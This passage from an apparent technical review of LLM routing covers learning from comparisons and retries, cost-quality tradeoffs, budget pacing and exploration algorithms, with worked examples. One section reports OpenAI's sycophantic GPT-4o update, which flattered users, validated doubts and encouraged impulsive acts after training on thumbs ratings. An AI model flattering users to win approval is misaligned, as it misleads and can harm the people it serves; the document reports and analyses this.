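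No user compared any answers in these experiments. On RouterBench, Chiang and colleagues drew the preferences at random from the formula above, using each model's average score on a benchmark as its hidden reward. The simulated user therefore had the same preferences for easy and hard questions from the same benchmark, and the router only had to learn which models suited each benchmark. The features describing each model also included these averages, except those for the new benchmark in the test just described. On MixInstruct, the researchers converted ChatGPT's comparisons of the answers into scores.

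Chiang and colleagues report regret curves but do not estimate the quality or savings that a service would get. They also did not test, on the same queries, a router that learns from ratings, so their experiments are good evidence for fine-tuning the encoder but do not show that a router learns more from comparisons than from ratings.

Zou and colleagues try to get comparisons without generating two answers. Their algorithm receives a reward for each answer and occasionally asks the user to compare two broad categories, such as comedies and horror films on a film site. On synthetic data, this reduced regret by more than 40% compared with learning from rewards alone.

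It is less clear what the question would be in model routing. Zou and colleagues' routing test used four benchmarks as categories, each tied to the model that did best on it, so comparing two categories amounted to comparing two models. Instead of asking people, the researchers generated the replies from a reward model fitted to complete scores on separate training questions, and these replies are probably better informed than a real user's would be.

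### A repeated query as a complaint

Users who don't rate an answer may still show that it failed them by asking again. Bae, Son and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials*, build a router on this signal, which requires no extra effort from the user. In their setup, queries wait in a queue. In each round, the system picks a query and either one model to answer it or two models to compare. If the user accepts an answer, the query leaves the queue. Otherwise the user retries, and the query returns to the queue. A poor choice of model therefore also lengthens the queue for other users.

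The probability that the user accepts the answer of model $j$, when the system shows the answers of the models in the set $S$, follows a *multinomial logit* rule:

$$P(j\mid x,S)=\frac{\exp(x\cdot\theta_j)}{1+\sum_{k\in S}\exp(x\cdot\theta_k)}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of rejecting everything. If $x\cdot\theta_j$ is 2 for one model and 1 for another, the user accepts the first model's answer 88% of the time when it appears alone. When both answers appear, the user picks the first 67% of the time, the second 24%, and neither 9%. Because users can choose neither, this rule can account for both answers being bad, unlike a simple duel.

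Bae and colleagues measure two kinds of loss. One is ordinary regret, with the probability of acceptance as the reward. The other is how much longer the queue is than it would be under a policy that knew every acceptance probability. They ran simulations on three sets of recorded scores, covering 11, 14 and 112 models. The table gives the average number of extra queries in the queue after 5,000 rounds.

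| Router | SPROUT, 14 models | EmbedLLM, 112 models | RouterBench, 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues' router, with a specially trained embedding | 0.3 | 54.6 | 3.7 |
| The same router with a standard embedding | 1.1 | 60.5 | 3.8 |
| An earlier contextual queueing bandit | 2.4 | 63.4 | 22.4 |
| CARROT, trained offline | 6.5 | 360.6 | 114.8 |
| Random choice of query and model | 202.0 | 364.4 | 330.3 |

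The comparison with CARROT, the offline router by Somerstep and colleagues, reflects both how each router chooses models and the order in which it serves queries. CARROT took queries in order of arrival, whereas Bae and colleagues' router also chose which query to serve next. It normally takes a query that it expects some model to answer acceptably. This keeps the queue short, but users whose questions no model handles well tend to wait longer. The routers differed less in completed work. On RouterBench, where 0.6 new queries arrived per round, Bae and colleagues' router completed 0.595 per round and CARROT 0.572.

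Bae and colleagues simulated the retries in this test. To get the probability that a user would accept a model's answer, they took the model's recorded score on the prompt, subtracted a penalty for its cost, and rescaled the result to between 0.1 and 0.99. A simulated user was therefore more likely to reject an answer if the model was expensive, although real users normally do not know what an answer cost the service. The test shows that the router can learn from acceptances and rejections that follow this rule, but not that real retries follow it.

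Bae and colleagues also used real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The logs do not mark retries, so the researchers inferred one when the same internet address sent two consecutive conversations with identical or almost identical opening prompts. Most queries had no retry, and the researchers removed many of those to make retries common enough to study. All the conversations were with one GPT-4 model, so this experiment tested only the order in which queries were served. After 25,000 rounds, their method left an average of 2.4 extra queries waiting, compared with about 125 for the best of the simpler rules.

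Retries are an imperfect measure of dissatisfaction. Someone may send the same prompt again to get a second poem, or because the connection failed. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the question so heavily that the system does not recognize it as a retry, or may switch to a competitor. Bae and colleagues count every query without a retry as satisfied, so a language model that drives users away could look successful, as could one whose wrong answers sound convincing. They leave users' patience, the effort of rewording and service delays to future work.

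### Whether approval measures quality

Thumbs ratings, comparisons and retries all record how a user reacted. That reaction is the best available evidence of taste and usefulness, but people can like an answer that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release because it flattered users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

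OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update partly to user ratings. Training for the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses." It describes this explanation as an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

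A/B tests did not catch the problem, because the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it based on the users' response and later called that decision wrong. The added training signal and the tests both relied on users' approval, so the tests were poorly suited to revealing a fault that approval had helped to cause.

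This happened in training, where the reward changes the model. A router cannot make any model more flattering, but if its pool contains a flattering model and a blunt one, thumbs ratings could lead it to send more and more queries to the flattering one. This would be hard to notice because the router's average reward would rise. A service could check for it by having experts or a judge with a strict rubric score a random sample of answers, which also avoids relying on users who choose to leave ratings.

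According to the *GPT‑5 system card*, OpenAI's router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and is continuously trained on measured correctness, users' preference rates for responses, and occasions when users switch models. Switching gives more specific feedback than a retry because the user also indicates which model would have been better.

These signals can conflict. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the router raised the share of people using reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew it for users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, cites a source who said that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because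 reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat model. Cost may also have played a part, since reasoning models are more expensive to run. A quick answer may be better for a casual question, but scoring against an answer key would give no credit for speed.

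## Weighing quality against cost

A router that learns only from quality scores is not rewarded for saving money. On the questions Taberner-Miller used, it would send most queries to Gemini, which costs 28 times as much as Mistral and scores 0.009 higher.

A service can account for cost in two ways. It can put a weight on cost, which sets how much quality each extra dollar must buy, and pay whatever bill results. Or it can limit its spending and have the router find the best quality within that limit. Each weight leads to some bill, so meeting a limit means finding the weight whose bill just fits. The service does not know that weight in advance, and the right weight changes whenever prices or queries change.

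### A weight on cost

The simplest cost-weighted reward is

$$r=y-\rho\,c$$

Here $y$ is the quality score, $c$ is the cost of the call in dollars, and $\rho$ is the amount of quality the service would give up to save a dollar on a query. At $\rho=5$, saving one cent is worth 0.05 of quality.

The table applies the formula to the average quality and cost of Taberner-Miller's three models.

| Model | Quality | Dollars per query | Reward at ρ = 1 | Reward at ρ = 100 | Reward at ρ = 1,000 |
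|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.793 | 0.000029 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.764 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.923 | 0.00053 | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.393 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.932 | 0.015 | 0.917 | −0.568 | −14.068 |

Two models have the same average reward when the weight $\rho$ equals the difference in their quality divided by the difference in their cost. As $\rho$ rises, Mistral overtakes Gemini at 0.009 / 0.01447, or about 0.62, and Llama overtakes Mistral at 0.130 / 0.000501, or about 260. Mistral therefore has the best average reward between these two values, which differ by a factor of more than 400.

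A contextual router applies the same formula to its predictions for each query. At $\rho=5$, it calls Gemini only if Gemini's predicted score is higher than Mistral's by more than 5 × 0.01447, or about 0.07. A hard question with predictions of 0.80 for Gemini and 0.70 for Mistral would go to Gemini, but most others would not.

Researchers often vary the weight on cost to trace a curve of accuracy against cost. Sridhar and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1,000 on three datasets, and their router, which also learns from predicted rewards, was more accurate than LinUCB at comparable cost. Its advantage in regret was largest at low and medium weights, probably because price determines most choices at high weights, so there is less to learn about quality.

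### Logarithms, caps and penalties

The −14 in the table is awkward for a bandit algorithm, because one expensive call can outweigh hundreds of ordinary rewards between 0 and 1. Most routers therefore compress the cost first. Taberner-Miller uses a logarithmic scale:

$$\tilde c_a=\frac{1}{3}\,\log_{10}\!\Big(\frac{c_a}{0.0001}\Big)$$

In this formula $c_a$ is the model's list price in dollars per thousand tokens, averaged over input and output. A price of $0.0001 gives a cost of 0, and a price of $0.10 gives a cost of 1. Llama gets a cost of 0, Mistral 0.333 and Gemini 0.583.

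With these costs, Mistral overtakes Gemini at a weight of 0.009 / 0.25, or 0.036, and Llama overtakes Mistral at 0.130 / 0.333, or 0.39. The two switching points are now only a factor of eleven apart, which makes the weight easier to set by hand. But a logarithm measures ratios, while a service pays in dollars, so each extra dollar is penalized far more between cheap models than between expensive ones. At Taberner-Miller's default weight of 0.3, Mistral's penalty is 0.100 larger than Llama's for costing $0.0005 more per query, as if $\rho$ were 200. Gemini's is a further 0.075 larger for costing $0.0145 more than Mistral, as if $\rho$ were about 5.

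Tsai and Tran multiply quality by a cost penalty instead of subtracting one. Their reward is $q\,e^{-\lambda\tilde c}$, where $q$ is quality, $c$ is cost, and $\tilde c$ is $\log(1+c)$ divided by its largest value in the dataset. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever it cost, so the router has no reason to choose a cheaper model for a query that no model can answer. If $c$ is in dollars, the logarithm has little effect, because $\log(1+c)$ is almost equal to $c$ for costs of a few cents.

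Bao and colleagues use a cap, and they also charge for delay and failure:

$$r=w_q\,g-w_c\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c}{c_{\max}}\Big)-w_\ell\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\ell}{\ell_{\max}}\Big)-p$$

Here $g$ is quality, $\ell$ is the time the call took, and $p$ is a penalty that adds 0.5 if the provider rejected the request for exceeding a rate limit and 0.3 if the answer came back in the wrong format. The default weights are 1.0 for quality, 0.4 for cost and 0.3 for delay. An answer that scores 0.9 for quality, costs half the cost cap and takes a third of the time cap gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6.

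The cap $c_{\max}$ needs to be chosen carefully. If it is one cent, the formula behaves like $\rho=40$ for cheaper calls, but a two-cent call and a two-dollar call both lose 0.4. Bao and colleagues' experiments also provide little evidence about the other terms, because they counted delay and failures as zero unless they had measured them.

### One router for many trade-offs

If the reward includes a weighted cost, what the router has learned no longer matches the objective once the weight changes. A router can avoid this by learning quality alone and subtracting the weighted cost when it chooses a model, as Taberner-Miller's does.

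Wei and colleagues make the user's weights part of the context. Their router, BaRP, receives the query together with two weights that add up to 1, $w^q$ for quality and $w^c$ for cost, and its reward is

$$r_t=w_t^q\,q_t-w_t^c\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c_t}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a cap on cost. A small network turns the weights into a vector, the router joins this vector to the query's embedding, and a second network gives each model a probability. In training, every query comes with randomly drawn weights, so the router practices on the whole range. In service, an operator can change the weights from one request to the next without retraining.

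Wei and colleagues trained BaRP on five sets of questions, then tested it on new questions from those sets and on three other sets. GraphRouter and RouterDC, the two learned routers in the comparison, train on complete scores.

| Method | Score on familiar sets | Score on new sets | Cost per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaRP | 73.6% | 66.1% | $0.47 |
| Always the largest model | 70.9% | 64.5% | $3.29 |
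| GraphRouter | 65.4% | 52.5% | $0.94 |
| RouterDC | 63.7% | 44.6% | $0.79 |

BaRP's lead over the largest model comes entirely from two datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On the other six, which come from RouterBench, the largest model is GPT-4, and BaRP averaged 79.5% to GPT-4's 79.6%. Natural Questions and HotpotQA used a separate pool of six open models. The largest of these may not be the best, and Wei and colleagues do not report the others' scores on these two datasets. The results are therefore better evidence that BaRP lowers cost than that it raises quality.

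Adjusting the weights did control the tradeoff between quality and cost. As the weight on cost rose from 0.2 to 0.8, average spending fell by about 80% and scores fell gradually, with the largest drops on Natural Questions and MMLU.

With equal weights, BaRP scored 74.3% on the familiar sets, compared with 65.6% for the best of three classic bandit algorithms and 61.7% for LinUCB, though the classic algorithms spent 20% to 37% less. Wei and colleagues conclude that routing needs a non-linear model, but their set-up put the linear algorithms at a disadvantage. The true reward multiplies the user's weight by the quality of the answer, whereas a linear model of the joined query and weight vectors can only add an effect of the query to an effect of the weights. The query therefore has the same influence whether the user cares only about price or only about quality. A linear model of quality alone,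 with the cost subtracted afterwards, would avoid this problem.

BaRP also received more feedback than a live router does. Each time it routed a query, it received only one model's result, but it went through the training data 100 times and could choose a different model for the same query on each pass.

### A total budget for a known number of queries

PILOT, the router by Panda and colleagues, takes a total budget $B$ for $Q$ queries and treats spending as a knapsack problem. Each query offers one item per model, whose value is the predicted quality and whose weight is the estimated cost. The router takes at most one item per query, before it sees the later ones, and the total cost must stay within $B$. It proceeds as follows:

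1. It divides the queries into bins and gives each bin an equal share of the budget, plus whatever earlier bins left unspent.
2. For each query, it estimates what every model would cost. It knows the length of the input, and for the output it uses the model's average length on earlier data.
3. It takes the fraction $z$ of the bin's budget that it has already used and computes the lowest quality per dollar it will accept:

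$$g(z)=\Big(\frac{U e}{L}\Big)^{z}\,\frac{L}{e}$$

4. It keeps the models whose predicted quality divided by cost is at least $g(z)$, and calls the one with the highest predicted quality.
5. If no model passes, it divides the money left by the number of queries left in the bin and keeps the models that cost no more than this. If there are still none, it stops with an error.
6. It deducts the cost and updates $z$.

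$L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest quality per dollar that the service's operator expects, and $e$ is about 2.718. The threshold starts at $L/e$, which every model passes, and rises toward $U$ as the budget runs out, until only models with quality per dollar close to $U$ pass.

Among Taberner-Miller's models, Gemini gives about 62 points of quality per dollar, Mistral 1,740 and Llama 27,300. With $L$ and $U$ set to the lowest and highest of these, Gemini drops out after 14% of the bin's budget is spent and Mistral after 61%, leaving only Llama. The rule compares a model's total quality with its cost, rather than its improvement over the next cheapest model, so an easy query that arrives early in a bin can go to Gemini for a quality gain of 0.001. Short bins spread this waste out but do not remove it.

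On RouterBench, Panda and colleagues report 93% of GPT-4's performance at 25% of its cost. They also compared the rule with a fixed penalty, which picks the model with the highest $P-\lambda C$, predicted performance minus weighted cost. For each budget, they chose in hindsight the $\lambda$ that worked best on the test queries.

| Total budget | Fixed penalty tuned in hindsight | PILOT's rule |
|---|---|---|
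| $0.25 | 0.6079 | 0.6557 |
| $0.50 | 0.6602 | 0.6840 |
| $1.00 | 0.7265 | 0.7240 |
| $1.50 | 0.7740 | 0.7814 |

PILOT's rule did clearly better than its rival at the two smallest budgets and about as well at the others. The rival had hindsight about only one number, although Panda and colleagues describe it as having "perfect hindsight." The best possible plan would use each model's actual score on every query and would do at least as well as either method.

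Panda and colleagues also do not explain PILOT's lead at $0.25. For any fixed $\lambda$, picking the model with the highest $P-\lambda C$ on each query gives the highest total predicted performance of any plan that costs no more. With the same predictions, another rule can do better only by spending more of the budget or because the predictions are wrong in its favor. The tuned penalty may have left part of the budget unspent.

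A larger difference between the experiment and a live service is that PILOT learned without a budget, on about ten times as many queries as Panda and colleagues later used for testing. They applied the budget only to the test, and the reported costs exclude the learning phase. Learning without the budget lets a service change its budget without retraining. But a new service with little money would have to pay for the learning too, and Panda and colleagues leave learning under a budget to future work.

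### A ceiling on average cost

Most services do not know how many queries they will get. Taberner-Miller's router therefore takes a ceiling $B$ on the average cost per query, and a *budget pacer* adjusts the penalty on cost as the bills come in. For each query, the router calls the model with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta_a\cdot x_t+\text{uncertainty bonus}-(\lambda_c+\lambda_t)\,\tilde c_a$$

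The first term is predicted quality and $\tilde c_a$ is the logarithmic cost. The weight $\lambda_c$ is fixed, while the pacer changes $\lambda_t$ after every call:

$$\bar c_t=0.95\,\bar c_{t-1}+0.05\,c_t$$

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\min\Big\{5,\ \max\Big\{0,\ \lambda_t+0.05\Big(\frac{\bar c_t}{B}-1\Big)\Big\}\Big\}$$

The first equation keeps a running average of actual costs, in which the weight of each call halves after about 14 more calls. The second raises the penalty when this average is above the ceiling and lowers it when the average is below. Economists call such a penalty a shadow price, because it measures what an extra dollar is worth to the service when money is short.

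Suppose the running average equals the ceiling of $0.00066, and the router then calls Gemini for $0.015. The average rises to $0.00138, and $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 0.054. If every later query went to Llama, the average would take 15 calls to fall back under the ceiling, and $\lambda_t$ would keep rising until then.

As a second safeguard, whenever $\lambda_t$ is above zero, the router also excludes every model whose list price exceeds the highest price in the pool divided by $1+\lambda_t$. This excludes Gemini, the most expensive model, until $\lambda_t$ returns to zero. Mistral's price is less than a fifth of Gemini's, so it is excluded only when $\lambda_t$ exceeds about 4.6. When $\lambda_t$ is between zero and 4.6, the penalty affects only the choice between Llama and Mistral.

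The pacer controls spending well. With steady prices, the router spent 98% to 100% of any ceiling low enough to limit its spending, but its quality under those ceilings is less impressive.

| Ceiling per query | Router's average quality | Quality without reading the query |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0003 | 0.875 | 0.863, from a random mix of Llama and Mistral at the same cost |
| $0.00066 | 0.890 | 0.923, from Mistral alone at $0.00053 |
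| $0.0019 | 0.918 | 0.923, from Mistral alone at $0.00053 |

At the lowest ceiling, the router gained 0.012 by using the query. At the other two, always calling Mistral would have given better results and cost less. This agrees with Taberner-Miller's own summary, which puts the router's quality about 0.35% below the envelope formed by the single models over a wide range of ceilings.

The logarithmic cost penalty is a probable cause. At the default fixed weight of 0.3, the router ranks Llama above Mistral on any query where it predicts that Mistral will be less than 0.10 better, even when the ceiling leaves enough money for Mistral. The unspent money goes to occasional Gemini calls, each of which costs as much as 28 Mistral calls. A penalty in plain dollars would have kept Mistral as the usual choice.

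When the cost ceiling was too high to affect its choices, the router scored about 0.928, or 96.4% of the oracle's 0.963. That is no higher than Gemini scored alone, so a service can gain from the router only through lower costs.

### When a price changes

The case for the pacer is stronger when a price changes without warning. Taberner-Miller ran 608 queries at normal prices, 608 with Gemini's price cut to 10 cents per million tokens, and 608 with the old price restored. The table gives average spending as a multiple of the ceiling, before the cut and after the price went back up.

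| Ceiling per query | With the pacer | Same bandit without the pacer | Fixed penalty, told of each price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0003 | 1.01, then 1.04 | 2.62, then 5.50 | 1.07, then 1.44 |
| $0.00066 | 0.99, then 1.00 | 1.50, then 4.13 | 0.57, then 2.14 |
| $0.0019 | 0.96, then 0.95 | 3.08, then 4.93 | 3.07, then 0.94 |

The router with the pacer spent between 0.95 and 1.04 times its ceiling in both periods. Without the pacer, the same bandit, which also gives less weight to old data, spent up to 5.5 times the ceiling. Having the new prices was not enough either, because a fixed penalty that suits one ceiling is too lax or too strict for another. While Gemini was cheap, the pacer let the router use it more, which raised average quality by 0.071 at the lowest ceiling and by 0.018 at the highest.

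No theorem guarantees this behavior. Regret bounds exist for bandits with a fixed total budget, but Taberner-Miller lists four differences that keep those bounds from applying here: a ceiling on the average instead of the total, the use of a running average of costs, the exclusion of expensive models, and the logarithmic scale. The evidence comes from simulations, in which spending never exceeded a binding ceiling by more than about 4%. The ceiling also does not limit the total bill, which doubles if traffic doubles.

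*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (Lee and Wong, 2026) proves that a similar router never exceeds its budget. This router also raises and lowers a shadow price, but it uses cautious estimates of both quality and cost, keeps a small reserve, and checks before every call that the remaining budget covers the most the call could use. If the budget falls short, the router takes a cheaper option or a free fallback, such as declining to answer. The proof covers budgets for computing time and delay as well as money. The router learns its estimates from a sample of queries that every model answers, and the budget excludes the cost of that sample. Lee and Wong tested the method only on synthetic data, with 28% of queries in the sample after an initial warm-up. It kept 97% to 98% of the value achieved by a router that knew the true averages.

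### Answers of unknown length

A budget is harder to keep because the router learns the cost of an answer only after the model has written it. In Taberner-Miller's data, prompt length explained less than 8% of the variation in the cost of a model's answers. List prices still ranked the three models correctly by cost on every validation prompt. When Gemini-2.5-Flash joined the pool, the ranking was correct on only 80% of prompts because the length of its answers varied so much.

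Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, study a service that stops as soon as its total spending reaches the budget, so one long answer can leave every later task unserved. In their example, the budget is 7.5 and there are two models. The predictable model always costs 4 and solves a task 75% of the time. The risky model always solves the task and costs 1 with probability 0.8 and 9 otherwise, an average of 2.6. Since the risky model is both better and cheaper on average, a router that applies any fixed penalty to average cost will choose it.

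With one task left, the risky model is the correct choice. With three tasks left, starting with the risky model solves 2.44 tasks on average, because there is a 20% chance that the first call ends the service, while starting with the predictable model and then using the risky one solves 2.55. With many tasks left, the risky model is again the better start, since the 4 units spent on the predictable model would pay for several cheap calls. No single weight can produce all three choices, so the penalty has to depend on how much money and how many tasks remain.

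The router estimates cost cautiously. It divides answer lengths into a few intervals, predicts for each model the chance that the answer will run past each boundary, and bases the cost estimate on the shortest length that the answer is unlikely to exceed. The cost penalty rises after a call that costs more than its share of the remaining budget and falls after a cheaper one. In a test on RouterBench with a budget of $10, the router scored a total of 18,673 with this estimate and 17,248 when it used a predicted average length instead. With a budget of $80, the two scores were equal.

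Qin and colleagues also adapted Taberner-Miller's router to a fixed total budget and compared it with their own, which scored higher at all fourteen budgets they tried on RouterBench. On a stream of mathematics problems, their router used 93% of its budget on average, while the three budget-aware rivals, including Taberner-Miller's, used 76% to 82%. The comparison favors a method designed for a fixed total, since a pacer that controls average spending does not track how much of the total is left. In the mathematics test, routers could also retry failed problems, and at a budget of $0.05 Qin and colleagues' router solved a third fewer problems without its rule for giving up. Part of its lead on that test therefore comes from when it stops trying, not from which model it picks.

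### A floor on quality

Some services instead want the lowest bill that keeps quality above a set level. With Taberner-Miller's models, a router that ignored the query would have to send about 82% of queries to Mistral and the rest to Llama to meet a quality floor of 0.90. This would cost 44 cents per thousand queries, compared with 53 cents for using Mistral alone. A router that could identify the easy queries would need to send fewer queries to Mistral.

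*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) describes a router that learns each user's preferences and minimizes cost while keeping quality above the required level with high probability. In the paper's experiments, personalization lowered the cost of routing without violating the quality requirement. Taberner-Miller suggests adapting the pacer to track average reward instead of average cost, but has not tested this. A minimum quality is harder to enforce than a maximum cost because the service knows the exact cost of every call but gets quality scores for only some calls, and those scores may be wrong.

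## Exploration: when to try a model the router is unsure of

A router's tradeoff between quality and cost is only as good as its predictions of quality, which are worst for the models it rarely calls. It can improve those predictions only by calling these models more often. But each extra call serves a real user, who may get a worse answer than they would have from the model the router would otherwise choose.

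Avoiding trials can lead to far more wrong answers than running them. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 90%, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The router tries each model once and from then on calls the one with the higher average score. There is a 7% chance (0.7 × 0.1) that A gets its first question right and B gets its first one wrong. B's average is then 0, and A's average can fall but never reach 0, so the router never calls B again. Over 100,000 queries, this produces about 20,000 more wrong answers than always calling B.

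In *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning*, Tekin and Liu (2026) describe the same problem in routers trained by reinforcement learning. Such a router can settle on a model that happened to do well on a few early queries, especially if the scores are noisy or arrive late.

### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest remedy is to call a random model on a small share $\varepsilon$ of queries and the favorite, the model with the highest predicted reward, on the rest. With $K$ models and favorite $\hat a$, the probability of calling model $a$ is

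$$P(a\mid x)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } a=\hat a\\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With random exploration, every model keeps receiving some queries, so poor early results can't exclude it permanently. But the random trials are chosen without regard to price or earlier results. In Taberner-Miller's pool, a router that called Mistral on all but a random 5% of queries would spend 76 cents per thousand queries instead of 53, because a third of the random trials would go to the more expensive Gemini. Average quality would fall by only 0.002.

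### LinUCB

LinUCB directs its trials at the models it knows least about. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each model's predicted reward and calls the model with the highest total:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\Big[x_t\cdot\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x_t^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_t}\Big]$$

The first term is the ridge estimate. The square root, or *width*, is large when model $a$ has answered few queries like this one, and $\alpha$ sets how much the width counts. After the reward arrives, the router updates the chosen model's record and refits its weights by ridge regression:

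$$A_{a_t}\leftarrow A_{a_t}+x_tx_t^{\top},\qquad b_{a_t}\leftarrow b_{a_t}+r_tx_t$$

In an invented example, the context has two numbers, which measure how much arithmetic and how much law a query involves. A query arrives with context (0.6, 0.8). Model 1 has answered many queries of both kinds, while model 2 has answered many on arithmetic but hardly any on law. Below, diag(50, 2) is the matrix with 50 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

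| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence $A$ | diag(50, 50) | diag(50, 2) |
| Estimated weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| Predicted reward | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62 |
| Width | √(0.36/50 + 0.64/50) = 0.141 | √(0.36/50 + 0.64/2) = 0.572 |
| Total with α = 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.677 |
| Total with α = 1 | 0.841 | 1.192 |

With $\alpha=0.1$ the router calls model 1, and with $\alpha=1$ it calls model 2. The choice switches at about $\alpha=0.19$, where model 2's bonus exceeds model 1's by 0.08, the same amount by which its predicted reward is lower.

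Suppose the router calls model 2 and the answer earns 0.9. Before the call, $b$ was (50 × 0.5, 2 × 0.4) = (25, 0.8). The update gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}50.36&0.48\\0.48&2.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}25.54\\1.52\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\theta\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.503\\0.484\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight for law rises from 0.40 to 0.48. The weight for arithmetic barely changes because it is based on much more evidence. For the same query, model 2's predicted reward is now about 0.689 and its width is about 0.497.

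With $\alpha=1$, model 2's total is still higher, so the router calls it again for the next query of this kind. If model 2 had instead earned exactly 0.62 every time, the router would have tried it 18 times on identical queries before returning to model 1. If both estimates were right, those trials would have lost 1.44 points of quality. With $\alpha=0.1$, model 2's total of 0.677 is below model 1's predicted reward, even without model 1's bonus. The router will therefore not try model 2 on such queries unless model 1's rewards drop or results on other queries raise the router's estimate for model 2.

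The right $\alpha$ depends on how noisy the scores are. If scores scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the predicted reward is roughly $\sigma$ times the width. For $\sigma=0.1$, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 adds about one standard error to the predicted reward, and an $\alpha$ of 1 adds about ten. Bao and colleagues use $\alpha=1$ by default.

### Thompson sampling

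Linear Thompson sampling explores by chance, but in proportion to its uncertainty. For each query, the router draws one plausible set of weights for every model and calls the model whose draw predicts the highest reward:

$$\tilde\theta_a\sim\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_a,\;v^2A_a^{-1}\big),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a\tilde\theta_a\cdot x_t$$

The setting $v$ has the same role as $\alpha$. In the example, the draws for model 1 have mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.141$v$, and those for model 2 have mean 0.62 and standard deviation 0.572$v$. Model 2 has the higher draw 45% of the time with $v=1$ and 9% of the time with $v=0.1$.

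This matters when feedback is slow. LinUCB makes the same choice for the same query until a new score arrives. If ratings take an hour, LinUCB with $\alpha=1$ sends every query of this kind to model 2 during that time, while Thompson sampling with $v=1$ sends just under half of them there. Taberner-Miller still preferred LinUCB because its totals are not random and so interact more predictably with the cost penalty.

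Tekin and Liu adapt Thompson sampling to a router for questions about images. The router sorts each query into a category and keeps a count for every model in that category, adding 1 for a correct answer and subtracting a fixed penalty for a wrong one. It draws a random set of preferences from these counts, and a neural network learns to earn reward while staying close to those preferences. Tekin and Liu report that this makes the router less likely to settle early on one model.

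Tekin and Liu acknowledge that the counts favor models the router consults often. If the penalty is 0.5 and every count starts at 1, a model with 60 correct answers out of 100 has a count of 41, and one with 10 out of 10 has a count of 11. The draws would on average give the less accurate model 79% of the preference, so the router could keep favoring a model it used often early on instead of exploring others.

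### SquareCB

LinUCB and Thompson sampling need a measure of uncertainty, which is easy to compute for a linear model and hard for a large neural network. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, avoid the need for one. Their algorithm, SquareCB, uses only the predicted rewards $\hat r_a$, and gives each model a probability that falls with its gap to the favorite:

$$p_a=\frac{1}{\mu+\gamma\,(\hat r_{\hat a}-\hat r_a)}\quad\text{for } a\neq\hat a,\qquad p_{\hat a}=1-\sum_{a\neq\hat a}p_a$$

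Here $\mu$ is the number of models, and a larger $\gamma$ means less exploration. With two models, $\gamma=100$ and a gap of 0.08, the weaker model gets 1 / (2 + 8), or 10% of queries. The prediction method can be anything from a linear formula to a neural network, as long as it could in principle represent the true average rewards.

In their theorem, $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{KT/(R+\log(2/\delta))}$. $R$ is an upper bound on how far the predictions' total squared error exceeds that of the best predictor of the same type, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. For three models with 26 weights each and 100,000 queries, $\gamma$ is roughly 23. With Taberner-Miller's average scores as the predictions, Gemini would get 53% of queries, Mistral 31% and Llama 16%. Average quality would be 0.025 below Gemini's. That loss is most of the 0.031 that a perfect choice for every query could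 add. The formula is designed for the worst case, so a service would probably want a much larger $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 1,000, Mistral would get 8% of queries and Llama 0.7%.

Sridhar and colleagues build their router on SquareCB, but in their setting calling one model can also give predicted rewards for related models. The router sets each model's probability by weighing the expected loss of calling it against the total prediction error the call could reveal for that model and related ones. A slightly weaker model can therefore get more calls if calling it reveals more about the others. Their analysis also assumes that every model keeps some minimum probability of being called, which the router can ensure by occasionally choosing a model at random.

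### The four rules on one query

The table shows the chance that each rule sends the worked example's query to model 2. The first case uses the evidence above. The second gives model 2 as much evidence as model 1, diag(50, 50), and keeps model 2's predicted reward at 0.62.

| Rule and setting | Model 2 little known | Model 2 well known |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| LinUCB, α = 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
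| LinUCB, α = 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling, v = 0.1 | 9% | under 0.01% |
| Thompson sampling, v = 1 | 45% | 34% |
| SquareCB, γ = 100 | 10% | 10% |

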